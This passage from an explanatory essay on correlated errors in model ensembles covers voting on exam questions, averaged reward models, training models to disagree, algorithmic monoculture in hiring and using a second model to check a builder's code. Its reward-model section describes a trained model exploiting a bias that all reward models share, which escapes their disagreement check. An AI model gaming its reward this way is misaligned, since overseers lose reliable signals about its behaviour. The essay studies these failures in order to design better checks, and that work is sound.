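But the accuracies in the Colombian study rule out this explanation. If 15 models with those accuracies failed independently, at least eight would be right on about 98% of questions. The vote would then be wrong on about six questions, but it was wrong on 48, so the models' errors must be correlated. Differences in question difficulty could cause this correlation without any shared misconception, as in Eckhardt and Lee's analysis.

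Manrique and colleagues also found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This seems like better evidence of shared misconceptions, but they don't compare it with a chance rate, which depends on how they calculated the figure. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, it is automatically 100% whenever only one model fails, and random choice among three wrong options would give an average of 67% when two fail. The excess over chance may therefore be much smaller than the gap between 87% and one in three.

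The 98.4% figure is even less informative. The study takes it to mean that the models collectively know the answers and that no unsupervised way of combining them can recover this knowledge. But 15 models that guessed at random would include at least one right answer on

$$1 - 0.75^{15} = 98.7\%$$

of four-option questions. The chance that somebody is right says little when there are nearly four times as many models as options.

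The study also tested only an equal vote. If models fail independently on questions with two options, the best rule weights each model's vote by $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the model's accuracy. With the accuracies in this study, the most accurate model would get about seven times the weight of the least accurate. That rule isn't optimal when errors are correlated, but a developer with labelled questions could learn better weights or drop the weak models from the vote.

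Some of the failures may have more direct remedies than adding another model. All 15 models missed one question whose answer was "both" and another whose answer was "none". Manrique and colleagues say that models tend to choose a specific, plausible option instead. This resembles a shortcut, and testers could check for it by rewriting the options. Other questions depended on a resolution that the prompt didn't include or a ruling too recent for the models' training data. On those questions, a model with access to the documents would help more than a sixteenth vote from a model without them.

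### Averaging scores that share a bias

Averaging has the same weakness when models give scores instead of answers. Developers use *reward models*, networks that rate another model's answers, to decide which behaviour to reinforce during training. Suppose they average $m$ reward models, and the error of each is a shared part $s$ plus a private part $n_i$, all of them independent. The error of the average then has variance

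$$\mathrm{Var}(s) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(n)}{m}$$

If the two parts are equally large, five reward models reduce the variance by 40%, and no number of them can reduce it by more than half.

The shared part is also more dangerous, because training pushes the model toward answers that score well. If all five reward models overrate long answers, the trained model will learn to write long ones. Using the lowest of the five scores doesn't prevent this, since the bias raises all of them. Disagreement among the reward models would expose an answer that exploits only one of them, but not a flaw they all share.

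### Training models to differ

Since separate training often isn't enough to make two models differ, developers can try to train them to differ. One approach trains two classifiers to match the labels on the training data but disagree on unlabelled inputs. Suppose the training photographs show water birds only against water and land birds only against land, while the unlabelled ones include mixed cases. If the first classifier relies on the background, the second can disagree on the mixed photographs by using the bird instead.

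With two possible labels, exactly one classifier is wrong whenever the two disagree, so their disagreement rate can't exceed the sum of their error rates. Suppose each is wrong on 10% of inputs and both are wrong on the same 5%. They then disagree on 10%. Raising disagreement to 20% could eliminate joint failures without reducing accuracy, but going beyond 20% requires new errors. Even below that limit, the extra disagreement may come from new errors and leave the shared ones untouched. The second classifier could satisfy the training objective by following an irrelevant feature, such as the photograph's brightness. Developers would need labelled examples of the mixed cases to tell whether this had happened.

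Training two networks to have dissimilar representations gives even less assurance, since networks with a low CKA can still give identical answers.

Developers could also change the data or the random seed. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, analyse when this can work, using proofs about classifiers with two labels. They ask how often all $k$ models trained from a single dataset will be wrong on a given input, and distinguish two causes:

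- the dataset lacks the information needed to get the input right, in which case retraining on it helps little;
- the training procedure's own randomness sometimes leads to a wrong answer, in which case new seeds can help.

A rare subpopulation illustrates the first cause. If it makes up a fraction $p$ of the population, a random sample of $n$ examples contains none of it with probability $(1-p)^n$. For a group of one in 10,000, that probability is 37% with 10,000 examples, about 1% with 46,000, and about 0.1% with 69,000. If the group is missing from the sample, all the models may fail on it, however many there are.

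For the second cause, they prove a guarantee that depends on how stable the training procedure is. Let $q$ be the probability that a single run gets the input wrong, over both the choice of data and the seed. Suppose also that two runs with the same seed but different samples of data agree on the input with probability at least $1-\rho$. If $q$ is below one half, then for at least a fraction $1-\sqrt{\rho}$ of training samples, $k$ runs with new seeds all fail with probability at most

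$$\left(2q + \sqrt{\rho}\right)^k$$

With $q = 0.05$ and $\rho = 0.01$, three runs would all fail together at most 0.8% of the time, for at least 90% of training samples. Stability produces variety because a stable procedure's errors depend mostly on the seed, which developers can easily change. However, training such stable models takes a lot of data, and Cohen and colleagues say that splitting the data among a few models is usually more efficient.

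When some available classifier could get every input right, training two models on separate halves of a fixed dataset gives a better worst-case guarantee against joint failure than training one model on all the data and using it twice. The guarantee improves by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the amount of data. However, each of the two models may be less accurate on its own than the model trained on everything.

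None of this helps much with a shortcut that nearly every training run learns. If $q$ is 0.9 on prompts with a negation, the guarantee doesn't apply, and two models trained on independent datasets of the same kind would still fail together on 81% of those prompts. Splitting a dataset doesn't remove the shortcut either, since the word-overlap rule, for example, would look about as reliable in a random half of MNLI as in all of it. A second dataset adds more if its cues differ from those in the first.

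### One combined model can beat several separate ones

If different models have different strengths, it may be better to combine them into a single model that everybody uses. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, make this case for hiring. They simulated firms choosing among 1,000 candidates whose true quality follows a standard normal distribution. Each algorithm's estimate adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. They compared three arrangements:

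- all firms share one ordinary algorithm;
- each firm has its own;
- all firms share the average of the separate algorithms' estimates.

In the simulation, the shared average selected the best candidates, separate algorithms were a close second, and the ordinary shared algorithm was last. A single estimate had a correlation of 0.89 with true quality, compared with 0.99 for the average of ten. Firms with separate algorithms collectively had the same information as the average, but each used only its own part of it.

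This advantage depends on the errors being independent, which Hedden and Raghavan themselves call implausible for real algorithms. If errors shared by all ten algorithms made up 60% of the noise variance, the average would correlate with true quality at only 0.93. Shared errors would also remove much of the advantage that separate algorithms have over an ordinary shared one.

Hedden and Raghavan also dispute the claim that a shared algorithm keeps more people out of work. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of candidates end up without one, whichever algorithms the firms use. In the résumé simulation by Kim and colleagues, language models left far more applicants without an interview than random choice did. The two findings are compatible because several firms can interview the same person. Hedden and Raghavan argue that an interview is often worth little to someone who doesn't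 get the job.

The argument doesn't apply to every use of a second model. In hiring, a job that one candidate loses goes to another, but no similar gain offsets a backup model's failure to catch a dangerous input. Merging two models into one also removes the warning their disagreement would have given, unless the system keeps the separate scores.

Hedden and Raghavan also warn that running every algorithm on every candidate may be too expensive, especially if each algorithm needs different information. They add that a shared system may learn too little about options that started badly. They simulated people repeatedly choosing whichever of two options had the better record so far. When everyone saw the same record, an unlucky start could make them all abandon the better option. Separate groups with separate records were more likely to produce enough evidence to identify it. Varied models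 can therefore help gather information even where one combined model would make better immediate decisions.

### A second model as a checker

A developer may use a second model to check the first one's work instead of repeating the task. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes measuring how independent the checker is by testing it on two sets of flawed programs, one with flaws made by the first model (the builder) and one with flaws from elsewhere. The ratio of the checker's two miss rates works like lift. If it misses 30% of the builder's flaws and 10% of the others, the ratio is 3, so flaws get past the pair three times as often as they would if the two models were independent. The flaws in the two sets need to be similarly difficult to spot, or the ratio may only reflect that the builder's are harder.

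Ghanem argues that using different organisations, or even different model vendors, can't guarantee a ratio near 1, because their models may have learned from much of the same public code. He suggests adding checkers that work differently, such as program analysers and formal proofs, for the kinds of fault they cover. He gives a plan for testing this proposal, but acknowledges that nobody has yet directly measured whether models that build, defend and attack software all fail together.

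A well-chosen test can also expose a mistake that all the programs share, which another vote can't. In the coding-agent experiment, a tester could have each program check whether the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 6. They do, but a program that uses the circle through all three points will return "no", and three programs with that mistake will agree on the wrong answer.
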